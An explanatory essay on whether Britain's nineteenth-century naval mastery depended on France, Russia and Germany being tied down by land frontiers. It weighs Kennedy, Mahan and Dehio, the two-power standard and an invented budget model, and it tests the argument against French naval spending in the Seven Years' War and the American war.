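# Did British naval supremacy in the nineteenth century depend on its rivals being occupied on land?

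## What was British naval mastery, and who could have challenged it?

From the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 to the start of the First World War in 1914, Britain had the strongest navy in the world. The Royal Navy guarded the routes to a growing empire, protected British merchant ships, hunted slavers and pirates, and made an invasion of the British Isles unlikely to succeed. For most of that century it did so on a small budget. Historians still argue about why the other great powers let this continue. One well-known answer, which the historian Paul Kennedy helped popularize, is that France, Russia and later Germany had land frontiers to guard and could not also pay for a rival fleet.

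### The meaning of naval mastery

Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), says a country has naval mastery when its maritime strength is "superior to any rival power" and it exerts, or could exert, that superiority far outside its home waters (quoted in Edwards 2017, *Leadership or Hegemony?*, a thesis on American sea power). Other states then find it extremely difficult to trade or operate by sea without at least that country's tacit consent.

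Kennedy held that a country can have naval mastery without a fleet stronger than all other navies combined. It can temporarily lose control of some stretch of sea, provided that ships from elsewhere can soon reverse the defeat. He also expected it to have many fleet bases, a large merchant marine and considerable wealth.

An older phrase, "command of the sea", means something narrower. For Julian Corbett, the British naval historian who advised the Admiralty before 1914, command meant control of the sea routes in wartime. He thought that in peacetime the phrase could only mean that a country had enough bases and ships to win command once war came. Kennedy's term covers this peacetime condition, as Edwards points out, so it suits a century in which Britain fought only one war against another great power, the Crimean War of 1854–56. But after Trafalgar the Royal Navy did not fight a full fleet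 action against a first-class European navy until the First World War, so any judgement of its superiority rests on comparisons of strength and on how other governments behaved.

In *Britain as Hegemon?*, part of his 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, Kennedy lists how Britain used its naval mastery. A squadron in the Tagus protected the Portuguese monarchy. British ships attacked the Algiers pirates in 1816, helped destroy the Turkish fleet at Navarino in 1827, and checked the Egyptian ruler Mehemet Ali at Acre in 1840. Whenever Russia and the Ottoman Empire came close to war, the fleet might appear before the Dardanelles. These places are all on the coast, whereas Britain stayed out of the wars in which Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France four years later.

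### Five great powers, one of them an island

The five great powers in 1815 were Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia. They met at the Congress of Vienna to settle Europe after Napoleon's defeat. According to the Mariners' Museum's *The Congress of Vienna and British Offshore Balancing Strategy* (2024), they agreed on a balance of power in which each would be strong enough militarily to defend itself against an attack by another.

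Four of the five great powers bordered another. Prussia was the most exposed, with Russia to the east, Austria to the south and, through its new lands on the Rhine, France to the west. Russia bordered Prussia and Austria in Europe, and also had long frontiers with the Ottoman Empire and Persia. Austria faced Prussia and Russia, and its Italian provinces brought its army close to France, with only the kingdom of Sardinia between them. The only great power France bordered was Prussia. Smaller states covered most of the rest of its land frontier, and the Pyrenees separated it from Spain. After 1871 the new German Empire inherited Prussia's position. It had a much larger population, and France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back.

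These four were continental powers, meaning that they shared land frontiers with other great powers. Britain was an insular power, with no other great power on its landmass. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval officer whose 1890 book shaped naval thinking, thought it a large advantage for a country not to be "forced to defend itself by land". Britain's king also ruled Hanover, a German state with exposed borders, until 1837, and Canada shared a very long frontier with the United States throughout the century, but neither obliged Britain to keep a mass army at home.

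The United States was an insular power in this sense, since no other great power had its home territory in the Americas, though nobody ranked it among the great powers in 1815. The insular/continental distinction depends only on geography, but the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online classifies states by their character. It reserves the name "sea power" for a state in which the sea dominates security, trade and identity, and finds only one among the great powers of 1914, the British Empire.

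Britain's possible challengers changed over the century. Kennedy (2017), in *The sea and seapower within the international system*, puts France and Russia first in the naval arms race late in the period, followed by the United States and Germany. Austria had an Adriatic coast and a modest fleet, and Prussia had hardly any navy before the 1850s. For most of the period, then, the powers that could have challenged Britain were France and Russia, singly or together.

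### From Trafalgar to 1914

- **1805:** Nelson's fleet defeats the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar.
- **1815:** Napoleon loses at Waterloo, and the Vienna settlement takes effect.
- **1827:** British, French and Russian ships together destroy the Turkish and Egyptian fleet at Navarino.
- **1840:** Britain acts against Mehemet Ali in Syria, over French objections.
- **1854–56:** Britain and France fight Russia in the Crimean War.
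- **1859–60:** France launches the armoured warship *Gloire*, and Britain answers with the larger, iron-hulled *Warrior*.
- **1870–71:** Prussia and its German allies defeat France and found the German Empire.
- **1884:** A press campaign about the navy's weakness leads to extra shipbuilding money.
- **1889:** Parliament passes the Naval Defence Act.
- **1894:** France and Russia complete their alliance, and the prime minister, Gladstone, resigns after a dispute over naval spending.
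- **1898 and 1900:** Germany passes two navy laws that commit it to a large battle fleet.
- **1902:** Britain allies with Japan.
- **1904 and 1907:** Britain settles its colonial disputes with France, then with Russia.
- **1905:** Japan destroys a Russian fleet at Tsushima.
- **1906:** Britain completes HMS *Dreadnought*, which makes every older battleship second-rate.
- **1914:** Britain enters the First World War with the largest fleet and Germany as its chief naval enemy.

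### How to compare two navies

Contemporaries and historians have measured naval strength in four main ways, each of which can mislead. The simplest is to count the ships in commission, meaning those crewed and ready for service. This shows what a navy could do at short notice but leaves out the reserve, which in peacetime could be most of the fleet.

A second method counts capital ships, the largest warships of a battle fleet. In 1815 these were wooden ships of the line, in the 1860s ironclads, and after 1906 dreadnoughts. The count works well while the type stays the same. When a new type appears, older ships lose much of their value and a rival can compete on more equal terms. The same two fleets may then look far apart or nearly equal, depending on which ships are counted.

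Tonnage, the third measure, accounts for the size of ships. But it adds together battleships and the cruisers that patrolled trade routes, and Britain, with an empire to police, needed more cruisers than anyone else. Much of its tonnage would have been far away when a war began in the Channel or the Mediterranean. Spending, the fourth measure, shows a country's effort in a single year, but a fleet is built up over twenty. Money also bought different amounts in different countries. Russia conscripted its sailors and paid them very little, whereas Britain relied on volunteers after 1815.

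The British fleet of 1815 was immense on paper, but many of its ships were in poor condition because of years of blockade in all weathers and hurried wartime building with unseasoned timber. The navy was also short of men. In wartime it had relied on impressment, the forcible recruitment of merchant seamen, and taking men from American ships had helped to bring on the War of 1812. Resuming the practice would have risked another war with the United States. British ministers knew all this, and it made them cautious in later disputes in the Caribbean and over the Oregon territory.

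The government then cut the fleet. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, the navy went from 152 battleships and 183 frigates in 1810 to 112 and 101 in 1820, but kept an overwhelming share of the world's naval tonnage. These counts deserve some caution, since the blog is a popular account and totals vary with whether hulks and ships under repair are included. Aspects of History's *Sea Power, Strategy, and Europe* describes Britain modernising the battle fleet and rebuilding the dockyards in the same decades, while making its savings in manpower. Both accounts can be right, because the fleet was rotten in 1815 and needed rebuilding. In both, Britain kept its lead through years when its own ships were fewer and often unsound. Its rivals must therefore have been weaker still, and their weakness also needs explaining.

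### The two-power standard

By the 1880s politicians wanted a simpler test of whether the navy was strong enough. The two-power standard gave them one, requiring the Royal Navy to at least equal the next two navies combined. *The Anatomy of Panic* (O’Shea, 2017), a study of public alarm about the navy, traces the idea to British naval officers who had no experience of a major naval war with modern ships and needed something to plan by. In the late nineteenth century the two powers were always France and Russia. The public took up the rule and kept it at the centre of debate until the twentieth century, although O’Shea calls it vague.

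Writers date the two-power standard differently. *Weapons and Warfare* says Britain was determined to keep it as soon as the Napoleonic Wars ended. Al Carns, a modern defence minister, traced it to the Naval Defence Act of 1889 in a written answer that appears in the UK Defence Journal's *Minister rules out two power standard for Royal Navy*. The later date is better for the formal policy. British governments had certainly compared their fleet with the French fleet and one other before then, but as a rough aim with no building programme tied to it.

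The rule did not specify how to measure naval strength, and the choice mattered. Two statements in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, show this. On 12 March 1888 the Commons was told that Britain's relative superiority was "undoubted" and would increase every year at the existing rate of spending. On 7 March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, asked the House to increase the navy's strength materially. Warships took years to build, so no foreign fleet could have overturned the balance in that time. But ministers now had to pass a different test, because after a second public alarm between the two dates, critics asked whether the navy could win a war against two enemies while also protecting trade.

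Some members of Parliament thought the method unsound. In the debate of 6 May 1889, one of them argued, according to Hansard, that estimates based on other countries' ships are "always erroneous". His example was the ironclad *Sultan*, which had sunk since Hamilton presented his figures. He worried more that France would build more ships in reply, and he asked where such a policy would end. The question was fair, because a rule that set the size of the British navy by the size of two others let ministers in Paris and St Petersburg partly determine British spending.

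### What it cost

Before the 1880s, Britain's reliance on its rivals' restraint at sea did it little harm, because their ministers did not compete hard for long. In *Britain as Hegemon?* Kennedy holds that no country or combination of countries seriously challenged British control of the seas for eighty years after Trafalgar. French scares, Russian building programmes and large American frigates caused alarm, but each alarm faded quickly. He thinks the Royal Navy at times probably had as much actual fighting power as the next three or four navies combined, even as its own numbers fell.

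Britain's naval mastery cost little. On Kennedy's figures, all the British armed services together consumed only about 2 to 3 percent of gross national product for more than fifty years after 1815, a far lower proportion than in the eighteenth or twentieth centuries. Defence spending averaged around £15 million a year in the 1840s and did not rise above £27 million in the more troubled 1860s, or 2.7 percent of a national product of about £1 billion. The navy alone cost less still, because the army took a large part of this money.

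Low spending as a share of national product does not prove that Britain faced no danger. Kennedy himself says it was also low because many British politicians and economists of the time disliked military spending on principle. Adam Smith had taught that armies and navies, though necessary, were unproductive, and that a state should keep them as small as safety allowed. The free-trade campaigners who followed Richard Cobden went further. A British government under such pressure would have looked for savings even with a moderately strong rival across the Channel. The percentage also leaves out interest on the enormous debt from the wars against France that had won Britain its supremacy.

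Naval supremacy became more expensive for Britain before it ended. According to Hansard, the Naval Defence programme of 1889 authorised up to £21.5 million for new ships, with £10 million spread over seven years and £11.5 million over five. Building and equipping these ships alone would take nearly £4 million a year at first. O'Shea finds that the scares of 1884, 1888 and 1893 each led to a massive shipbuilding programme, and that together they raised naval spending to unprecedented peacetime levels. Britain could still afford it. By Kennedy's account, it outspent every naval rival except the United States before and during the First World War.

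## What exactly does the argument claim?

The continental distraction argument claims that Britain's naval rivals were weak because their armies cost so much. The French, Russian and later German governments funded their armies first and spent only what was left on ships. While little was left, Britain could keep its naval lead cheaply. Once a continental power could afford both an army and a fleet, that lead became expensive to keep and then uncertain.

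Mahan had most of this idea in 1890. Later historians, including Kennedy, added to it, and they did not all mean the same thing by it.

### What Kennedy wrote

Readers usually credit the argument to Kennedy, but his own books give more weight to British industry and money. According to the publisher's summary of Kennedy (2017), *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery*, a new edition of the 1976 book, Britain's fortunes at sea "have always been bound up with its economic growth". Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, reduces the later part of the story to a lagging economy that weakened the Royal Navy. On that account, the main cause of both the rise and the fall was domestic. Hough (1976), in *Blind eye*, a review for a London weekly, called the 1976 book full of inaccuracies and contradictions, citing its claims about 1914.

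The 1976 book is also part of an old dispute about how Britain should fight. The "maritime" school wanted to rely on the fleet, blockade and colonial expeditions, while the "continental" school thought Britain also had to help defeat its enemies on land. Kennedy returned to the dispute in "Mahan versus Mackinder", an essay in *Strategy and Diplomacy 1870–1945* (1983). Halford Mackinder, a British geographer, argued in 1904 that the long period in which sea powers had the advantage was ending. The distraction argument is closer to the continental school, because it makes the British fleet's lead depend on events on land.

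In his 1987 chapter *Britain as Hegemon?*, Kennedy describes Britain's strength first in industry, then in the navy, the colonial empire and finance. Around 1860 the United Kingdom produced about half of the world's iron and coal, and more than a third of the world's merchant ships flew its flag. British investors sent about £6 million a year abroad in the decade after Waterloo and £75 million a year between 1870 and 1875.

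In the chapter, Kennedy does not attribute the lack of a serious challenge at sea to the cost of French or Russian armies. Two of his phrases sound like the distraction argument, but he uses both to explain why Britain could manage with a small army. He writes that an "equilibrium between the continental Great Powers" generally prevailed for six decades after 1815, and says the mid-Victorians reasoned that it made a full-scale British commitment in Europe unnecessary. He also writes that much of the empire existed in a "power-political vacuum" until 1880, which allowed Britain to keep few troops in the colonies.

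The wider thesis of Kennedy's 1987 book also starts from production. The New York Review of Books quotes his conclusion that all the major shifts in military power "have followed alterations in the productive balances". It also quotes the phrase "strategical distraction", but there Kennedy means Britain's own overseas possessions and trade, which both strengthened and distracted the country.

Kennedy explained the end of British mastery in similar terms. Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, reports a 1990 letter in which Kennedy described two ways a state's commitments can outgrow its capacities. In the "German variant" the commitments grow, as in an intensive war, while in the "British variant" the capacities shrink, as when a country loses its economic competitiveness. Kennedy wrote in 2017 that the Industrial Revolution reinforced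 British power only briefly, then quickly generated rival naval powers.

Kennedy applied the idea of distraction to the wars before 1815, in which he saw French effort divided between the continent and the sea. Extending it to the century after Waterloo is reasonable, and his 1987 chapter contains much of the material for doing so. But the more specific claim that land threats held down the naval budgets of France, Russia and Germany for most of a century goes further than that chapter, so it needs its own evidence.

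### Mahan on threats and temptations

Mahan stated the mechanism more directly. In *Elements of Sea Power*, the opening chapter of his 1890 book, he listed six conditions that affect a nation's sea power and put geographical position first. He thought a nation could direct its whole effort at the sea only if it had no land frontier to defend and was not "induced to seek extension of its territory" on land.

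His two examples turned to the land for different reasons. Holland had to keep a large army and fight expensive wars to stay independent, and this exhausted it early. French governments often neglected the sea to pursue expansion on the continent, "sometimes wisely and sometimes most foolishly", and at least sometimes they did so by choice rather than to meet a threat.

This difference affects how much the argument can explain. A serious threat on land leaves a government little choice about paying for an army, but a government can turn down a chance to expand. If France after 1815 kept a large army partly because it hoped to regain territory towards the Rhine, then its naval weakness was partly a choice, which another French government could have made differently.

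Mahan also gave reasons for French weakness at sea that have nothing to do with hostile neighbours. France had coasts on both the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, and its two fleets could unite only by passing through the Straits of Gibraltar. Until it built up Cherbourg, it had no port for ships of the line east of Brest. France was also a pleasant country that produced more than its people needed, so fewer of them had a reason to look for a living overseas.

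Mahan thought the land wars used up wealth, while consistent use of France's position on the sea would have added to it. The army therefore left France with fewer ships, both because it took money from the fleet in the current year and because it deprived France of trade that would have enlarged later budgets.

By 1910 Mahan was worried that Germany might escape the problem. The Spectator (1911) quotes a passage in which he imagines Germany, after the fall of Great Britain, with a supreme navy and a supreme army that could easily spare a large force for service overseas, which he called "one of the possibilities of the future". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The geopolitics and grand strategy of Alfred Thayer Mahan*, he and others expected the twentieth century to repeat the struggles for naval mastery that he had described in his books.

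### Dehio, Graham and Reynolds

Ludwig Dehio (1888–1963), a German historian and archivist, put the balance of power at the centre of his account of modern European history. He treated that history as a series of bids for hegemony, meaning domination of the continent by one state. Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV and Napoleon each made such a bid before Germany did. *Ludwig Dehio* (1988) reprints his essay on Germany in the two world wars, with an introduction.

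Each bid led to a conflict between the strongest state on the continent and "the reigning maritime power", which in the later cases was Britain. Each also provoked a coalition. Dehio thought the coalitions always won because powers on the edges of Europe could bring in resources from outside it, the maritime powers from overseas and Russia from Eurasia.

The edge powers gained from this arrangement by expanding in the rest of the world while they kept any one state from winning the continent. The introduction to the reprint describes Britain's growth into a world power as part of what the continent had to accept in return for the freedom of its separate states. On this view, British expansion depended on Europe being divided.

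British policy may also have helped to keep Europe divided. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Dehio's book *The Precarious Balance*, describes England's policy of ruling the sea as the backbone of Europe's divisions. To the extent that this is right, Britain caused some of the distraction it benefited from.

The passage closest to the budget argument is in the introduction, not in Dehio's own essay. According to that passage, when the German Empire tried to challenge Britain, it first had to seek unity on the continent, because only then could it shift its land forces entirely to the sea.

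Thompson, a political scientist at Indiana University, tested several of Dehio's generalizations for the years 1494 to 1945. He measured how far one state dominated land power in Europe, using the sizes of armies, and how far one state dominated sea power worldwide, using counts of major warships and, from 1816, naval spending. Peaks of dominance on land alternated with peaks of dominance at sea.

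That pattern fits a link between European equilibrium and British mastery. But it is weak evidence for the distraction argument, because Thompson's school, long-cycle theory, counts only five global wars in the whole period. He also suggests a different mechanism, in which a rising continental challenger frightens others into concentrating sea power again. His data cannot show whether a particular government went without battleships because it had to pay for infantry.

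Other historians approached the question through the Pax Britannica, the relative peace that followed the Napoleonic Wars. Ross (2012) notes in *Deterrence through Strength* that critics have questioned both whether the period was so peaceful and whether British might produced the peace. Gerald Graham, one of these critics, treats the Pax Britannica as an illusion in one of the lectures published as *The Politics of Naval Supremacy* (1965). David Reynolds reversed the usual order of cause and effect, arguing that peace sustained the Pax. If he is right, British supremacy lasted partly because no general war tested it.

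### Busy rivals and evenly matched rivals

These writers give two accounts of how the continent protected Britain. In the "busy" version, the continental powers threaten each other, fight or prepare to fight, and spend their money on armies. In the "evenly matched" version, no continental power can defeat the others, so Europe stays quiet and nobody controls enough of it to challenge Britain at sea. The Mariners' Museum applies the second version to 1815, saying that the balance among the four mainland powers created political conditions that favoured Britain.

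In one version of the argument, Britain's rivals had less money for their fleets because threats on land made them spend it on armies. If that is right, rival fleets should have grown in calm decades, when safe frontiers allowed governments to cut their armies.

In the evenly matched version, British supremacy depends on no single state dominating the continent. A dominant state would have no dangerous neighbour left, and could also use the shipyards, sailors and taxes of the countries it controlled. If this version is right, rival fleets should stay small in a calm and balanced Europe.

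The two versions therefore disagree about the decades after 1815, when the great powers did not fight each other for almost forty years. British naval supremacy should have been in danger during this period if it depended on rivals being busy with wars on land, but safe if it depended on their being evenly matched. Someone who switches between the versions can explain every outcome, by citing war when there was war and the balance of power when there was peace.

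Cost and balance do overlap in one situation, when two neighbours each keep a very large army only because the other does. Their frontier is quiet and neither can win, but both spend as heavily as if a war were coming. This armed peace keeps their fleets small. It protects Britain less than it may seem to, because the two neighbours could agree to cut their armies or become allies, and either step would release money for ships.

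### The argument as a budget

In its simplest form the argument is a subtraction:

**money for the fleet = total defence resources − what the land threat demands**

In an invented example, two continental rivals, A and B, each have 100 units of defence resources and need 75 of them on land. Britain has 80 units but needs only 25 on land, mostly for its empire.

| | A's fleet money | B's fleet money | A and B together | Britain's fleet money |
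|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 − 75 = 25 | 100 − 75 = 25 | 50 | 80 − 25 = 55 |
| A's land need falls to 40 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 25 | 85 | 55 |
| A's resources grow to 160 | 160 − 75 = 85 | 25 | 110 | 55 |

At the start the two rivals have two and a half times Britain's resources, but Britain has slightly more to spend at sea than both of them together. In this example the difference comes entirely from the cost of the land frontiers. Britain loses its lead if A becomes safer on land, or if A becomes richer while its frontier stays just as dangerous. In both cases A alone has more money for ships than Britain.

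A modest change on the continent could erase Britain's initial lead. If A's land need fell only from 75 to 70, the rivals together would have 55 for their fleets, the same as Britain. A's fleet gets only what is left after its land need is met, so its fleet money changes by a much larger percentage than its total resources. If A's resources grow by 10 percent, from 100 to 110, its fleet money grows by 40 percent, from 25 to 35. The same 10 percent growth in Britain raises its fleet money by about 15 percent, from 55 to 63.

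The example adds the two rivals' fleets together, as the two-power standard did, which assumes that A and B would fight on the same side. They are unlikely to do so if each keeps an army because it fears the other. A third power has to threaten both of them if land threats are to keep both fleets small and still leave A and B free to combine. France and Russia were in this position once they had allied against Germany.

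Whether the rivals could combine their fleets also matters. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that when every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other, fighting strength grows with the square of numbers. Suppose each unit of fleet money in the example buys one ship. Under Lanchester's rule, a British fleet of 55 that fought a united enemy fleet of 50 to the finish would have about 23 ships left. If it fought two fleets of 25 one after the other, it would have about 42 left. The division of the French squadrons between two coasts, which Mahan noted, therefore helped Britain even when spending was nearly equal.

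The subtraction treats the total as fixed, but a frightened government can raise taxes or borrow, which could reverse the result. Suppose a crisis increases A's land need from 75 to 95 and persuades its parliament to raise the total from 100 to 130. A now has 35 for its fleet instead of 25, so its fleet grows during a threat on land. The argument works only where governments could not or would not raise the total much. That may have been true of Russia, which was poor, but is less obviously true of France.

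### Helped, or was necessary?

Land threats to Britain's rivals may have helped Britain keep its naval supremacy, or they may have been necessary to it, and the two claims need different evidence. The threats helped if, without them, the rivals would have built larger fleets and Britain would have had to spend more or accept a smaller lead. They were necessary if, without them, Britain would have lost its supremacy even after a full effort to keep it.

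The example shows how much these claims differ. When A needs only 40 units on land, Britain needs 90 units for its fleet to restore its old lead of 5. It still spends 25 on land forces, so its total rises to 115, about 44 percent more than its original 80. That increase would have raised British defence spending from Kennedy's 2 to 3 percent of national product to roughly 3 to 4 percent. The example's numbers are invented, so this gives only a sense of scale, but the eighteenth-century state had spent a far larger share of national product on defence.

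Britain also had plenty of money to draw on. In the 1987 chapter, Kennedy puts British income from overseas investments at over £50 million a year by the 1870s. This was nearly twice the highest annual defence budget of the 1860s. The income belonged to private investors, but Parliament could tax it.

Politics makes the case that Britain needed its rivals to be occupied on land stronger than it looks from these figures alone. Kennedy thinks the British state had too small a bureaucracy, and too little control over trade and industry, to mobilise for all-out war without a great upheaval. A thrifty Parliament might also have refused a peacetime request for almost half as much money again. But its resistance had limits, since governments did find money during the naval scares of the 1880s and 1890s.

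The claim that land threats to Britain's rivals helped it is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that they were necessary, at least for most of the century. Those threats may have let Britain spend less on a supremacy it could have maintained anyway. To establish necessity, a historian would have to show that a rival freed from its land frontier could have outbuilt Britain even if Britain built as fast as it could, and also that the rival would have wanted to. A government that spent less on its army might have built railways or cut taxes instead.

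Other causes complicate both claims. The settlement of 1815 gave Britain colonies that served as naval bases along the sea lanes, according to the Mariners' Museum, and no rival had a comparable set. The historian Andrew Lambert holds that Britain itself discouraged challengers. If several causes each made a challenge unattractive, removing one might have changed very little.

### What the argument predicts

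If the argument is right, the historical record should show several things:

- A rival's fleet grows after its land frontiers become safer, and it shrinks or stagnates after they become more dangerous. The change may take some years to appear, because warships were slow to build.
- Of two continental powers of similar wealth, the one with the safer frontier spends a larger share of its defence money on the navy.
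- A continental power whose economy outgrows its neighbours' can build a large fleet even though its frontiers are no safer.
- An insular power can build a large fleet whatever happens on the European continent, once it has the money and the wish to do so.
- British naval spending rises when a rival becomes safer or richer, and can fall when rivals are in trouble on land.

The evenly matched version of the argument changes the first of these predictions. Rival fleets should stay small through a long calm, and the danger to Britain should appear when one continental power starts to become much stronger than the others.

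Wars, alliances and diplomatic crises are better evidence of a land threat than army spending, because historians can date them without looking at the budget. Using army spending makes the test partly circular. If a government divides a fixed sum between its army and navy, more for one means less for the other, whatever the reason. A government might also enlarge its army to put down revolution at home or to please its officers, rather than to face a foreign enemy.

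Timing alone cannot settle the matter either. A fleet may grow because a new type of warship has made older ones obsolete, because a new government wants prestige, or because Britain has just started building. The strongest support for the argument comes from cases in which a rival changed its naval spending soon after its position on land changed, while other important conditions stayed the same. Cases in which a rival was safe on land and had money to spend but still did not build warships weaken it most.

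## Did the wars before 1815 show the same pattern?

Two eighteenth-century wars between Britain and France allow a rough test. In the Seven Years' War (1756–63), France fought a major land war in Germany as well as a naval war against Britain, and it lost Canada. In the American war (1778–83), France had no enemy to fight on land in Europe, and its fleet helped the American colonists win their independence. French naval spending was several times higher in the American war, which fits the continental distraction argument, but other conditions had changed too.

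### War on land and at sea, 1756–63

The French navy had also lost money to the army under Louis XIV. Dull, in *The French Navy and the Seven Years' War*, describes his fleet of the early 1690s as the most powerful in the world. But the king was at war with much of Europe, so he laid up his ships and cut construction to save money for the army. When he died in 1715, France had 48 ships of the line, fewer than half as many as twenty years earlier.

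The same thing happened in the 1740s, when France fought Austria and then Britain as well. France had only 38 ships of the line on the eve of war with Britain in 1744, while Britain kept 80 to 90 throughout the war. By the summer of 1745 the French navy minister was complaining that the navy had run out of credit. Dull thinks the attack on Austria in 1741 was probably Louis XV's worst miscalculation. Nobody had threatened France, but the king saw a chance to cripple an old rival. He was responding to one of the temptations on land that Mahan distinguished from threats.

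France built quickly once peace returned, launching 34 ships of the line between 1749 and 1754 against Britain's 15. But at the end of 1752 lack of money virtually halted the restocking of the dockyards, and by early 1755 the fleet was short of cannon and at least two years from being ready to mobilise fully. France was not fighting anyone in Europe at the time, but the war of the 1740s had cost it almost a billion livres, nearly four years of royal income, and much of that was borrowed. Debt from a land war could therefore hold back a fleet for years after the fighting stopped.

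The Swedish naval historian Jan Glete measured fleets by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, because he thought counts of ships and guns were often misleading. In *The Atlantic Battle Fleets and the Struggle for America, 1720-1790* (1992), he estimated that the British navy grew from about 275,000 tons in 1755 to 375,000 in 1760. The French navy then had around 160,000 tons, less than half the British total.

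France kept building warships in those years, at least two thirds as much tonnage as Britain, even with an army in Germany. Its fleet failed to grow because it lost ships faster and faster. Glete adds that France had not trained enough officers and sailors for its larger navy, and that Spain, the other large naval power likely to help it, stayed out of the war until 1762. More money would have helped with some of this, but a government could not buy experienced crews in the middle of a war.

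Chaline (2012), in *Everywhere in the world. The French Navy and the American War 1778-1783*, puts French naval spending from 1756 to 1763 at 295 million livres, or about 37 million a year, but gives no army total for those years. Popular accounts often cite figures for 1760 instead, when the French army supposedly received £7 million and the navy £0.5 million. Weapons and Warfare's *Trafalgar* gives these figures without a source.

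At roughly 23 livres to the pound, £0.5 million would be under a third of the French navy's average annual spending during the war. Spending may have been very low in 1760, since the French government had run into a financial crisis in 1759 and Dull describes a reduced naval budget. But nothing confirms the ratio of fourteen to one, and the argument that France was distracted does not depend on it.

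### War at sea alone, 1778–83

France began to rebuild its fleet in 1760–61, before the Seven Years' War ended, and continued once the continent was at peace. From 1761 to 1770 it launched about 120,000 tons of warships, as did Britain, and Spain launched another 75,000. By 1770 France and Spain, both ruled by Bourbon kings, together had 385,000 tons against Britain's 350,000. Glete calls the French buildup a deliberate choice by a government that now valued trade and colonies above dominance in Italy, Germany or the Netherlands.

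In 1778 France joined the American colonists against Britain, and Spain joined France the next year. Austria and Prussia went to war over Bavaria in 1778, but France stayed out, although it was Austria's ally. In the chapter "Critical Discussion of the Maritime War of 1778" of his 1890 book, Mahan says that England tried to stir up trouble for France on the continent and that the Bourbon governments avoided it.

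Chaline has French spending on both services for five years of this war, in millions of livres:

| Year | Navy | Army |
|---|---|---|
| 1778 | 85 | 92 |
| 1779 | 131 | 105 |
| 1780 | 144 | 108 |
| 1781 | 147 | 111 |
| 1782 | 183 | 114 |
| **Total** | **690** | **530** |

During the American War of Independence, the French navy received an average of 138 million livres a year, between three and four times its average in the Seven Years' War, partly because building and fitting out ships had become more expensive. Chaline considers this the only war of the old monarchy in which the navy mattered more than the army, and he attributes the navy's large share to peace in Europe and Britain's lack of a continental ally.

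France, however, did not shrink its army to pay for the fleet. Army spending rose every year, although the army had little fighting to do in Europe. Between 1778 and 1782 total spending on the army and navy grew by about 120 million livres, and about four fifths of the increase went to the navy. France paid for the war mainly by borrowing. Peace on land therefore helped the navy by sparing France a campaign in Germany, which would have used some of the same loans.

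This spending changed the balance at sea, though not by itself:

| Navy (displacement tons) | 1760 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 375,000 | 370,000 |
| France | 160,000 | 270,000 |
| Spain | about 130,000 | 200,000 |
| Netherlands | neutral | 70,000 |

In 1760 the British navy was more than twice the size of the French. In 1780 it was still more than a third larger, but the French and Spanish fleets together were larger than Britain's. Britain also made an enemy of the Netherlands, which it attacked to stop Dutch trade with the Americans. The French, Spanish and Dutch fleets together had nearly 50 percent more tonnage than the British.

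In the Seven Years' War, British squadrons shut the French fleet in its ports. In the American War of Independence they could not blockade Brest, the main French base on the Atlantic, and French convoys crossed the ocean throughout the war. Once the convoy system was working, losses in the French colonial trade stayed below 10 percent. In September 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy out of Chesapeake Bay, and the British army trapped at Yorktown surrendered the next month.

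The Bourbon fleets achieved less in Europe. In 1779 a Franco-Spanish fleet with nearly twice as many ships as the British entered the Channel to cover an invasion. By Mahan's account of the war in European waters, sickness and poor preparation ruined the attempt, and the fleet captured one ship of the line in over fifteen weeks at sea. Britain also relieved Gibraltar three times and in 1782 beat the French at the battle of the Saints in the Caribbean. Larger budgets had given France and Spain more ships, but they could not use them well together.

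### What else had changed

Spain's part in the American war is hard to separate from the quiet on the continent. The Spanish government built its fleet mainly to defend its American colonies, and had reason to do so whether or not France was fighting in Germany. But Vergennes, the French foreign minister, thought France could not win alone, and he waited for Spain before trying anything decisive. If Spain had stayed neutral, as it did for most of the Seven Years' War, France would have faced a British fleet larger than its own, even while at peace on land.

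Britain also mobilised late. France and Spain usually built their warships in peacetime in state dockyards, whereas Britain waited for war and then hired private shipbuilders on credit. This saved money between wars and worked as long as Britain started in time. But the American war began as a rebellion inside the British Empire, and ministers feared that preparing the fleet would give France an excuse to intervene. Glete thinks the delay gave France at least two years' head start in shipbuilding, and that this lead proved decisive in 1781.

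Britain was distracted too, because its ships had to watch the American coast, carry and supply an army across the Atlantic, and hunt American privateers. When the war with France began in 1778, Britain had 66 ships of the line in commission against 52 French, by Chaline's count, but many of the British ships were scattered. By the summer of 1779 France and Spain together had 121 in commission against Britain's 90.

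Peace on the continent did not always produce a large French fleet. Europe had no major war in the dozen years after 1721, its longest peace of the century, and for most of that time France and Britain were allies. The French launched 25 ships of the line between 1720 and 1728, but mostly to replace old ones. In 1740 the French navy totalled around 90,000 tons, and Glete sees no sign that France was trying to win command of the sea. France had much the same opportunity in the 1720s as in the 1760s, but its government did not yet want to fight Britain for trade and colonies.

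### Did Britain need allies on the continent?

When war with revolutionary France began in 1793, British ministers thought it had been a mistake to fight the American war without a continental ally, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*. They took the Seven Years' War as their model and planned to send a small army to the Low Countries to support the larger German forces. The fleet would keep the French in European waters, leaving other British forces free to capture French colonies.

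Brendan Simms, a historian of European politics, makes a broader case for allies in *Three Victories and a Defeat*, his book about Britain's rise and the loss of its American colonies. According to Publishers Weekly, he thinks British security depended on keeping the Low Countries and the Holy Roman Empire under friendly control. The British then came to trust the navy alone and alienated their neighbours, which helped widen a quarrel with the colonists. Penguin's summary of the book also mentions Britain's link with Hanover and treats British power in Germany as more important than the overseas empire.

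Simms's argument is partly about money and partly about the balance of power in Europe, since a friendly buffer also stopped France from dominating its neighbours and using their ports. Dull says the ports of the southern Netherlands, now Belgium, could have sheltered an invasion fleet aimed at England's vulnerable east coast. Britain therefore had reason to care who held them even if French naval budgets stayed the same.

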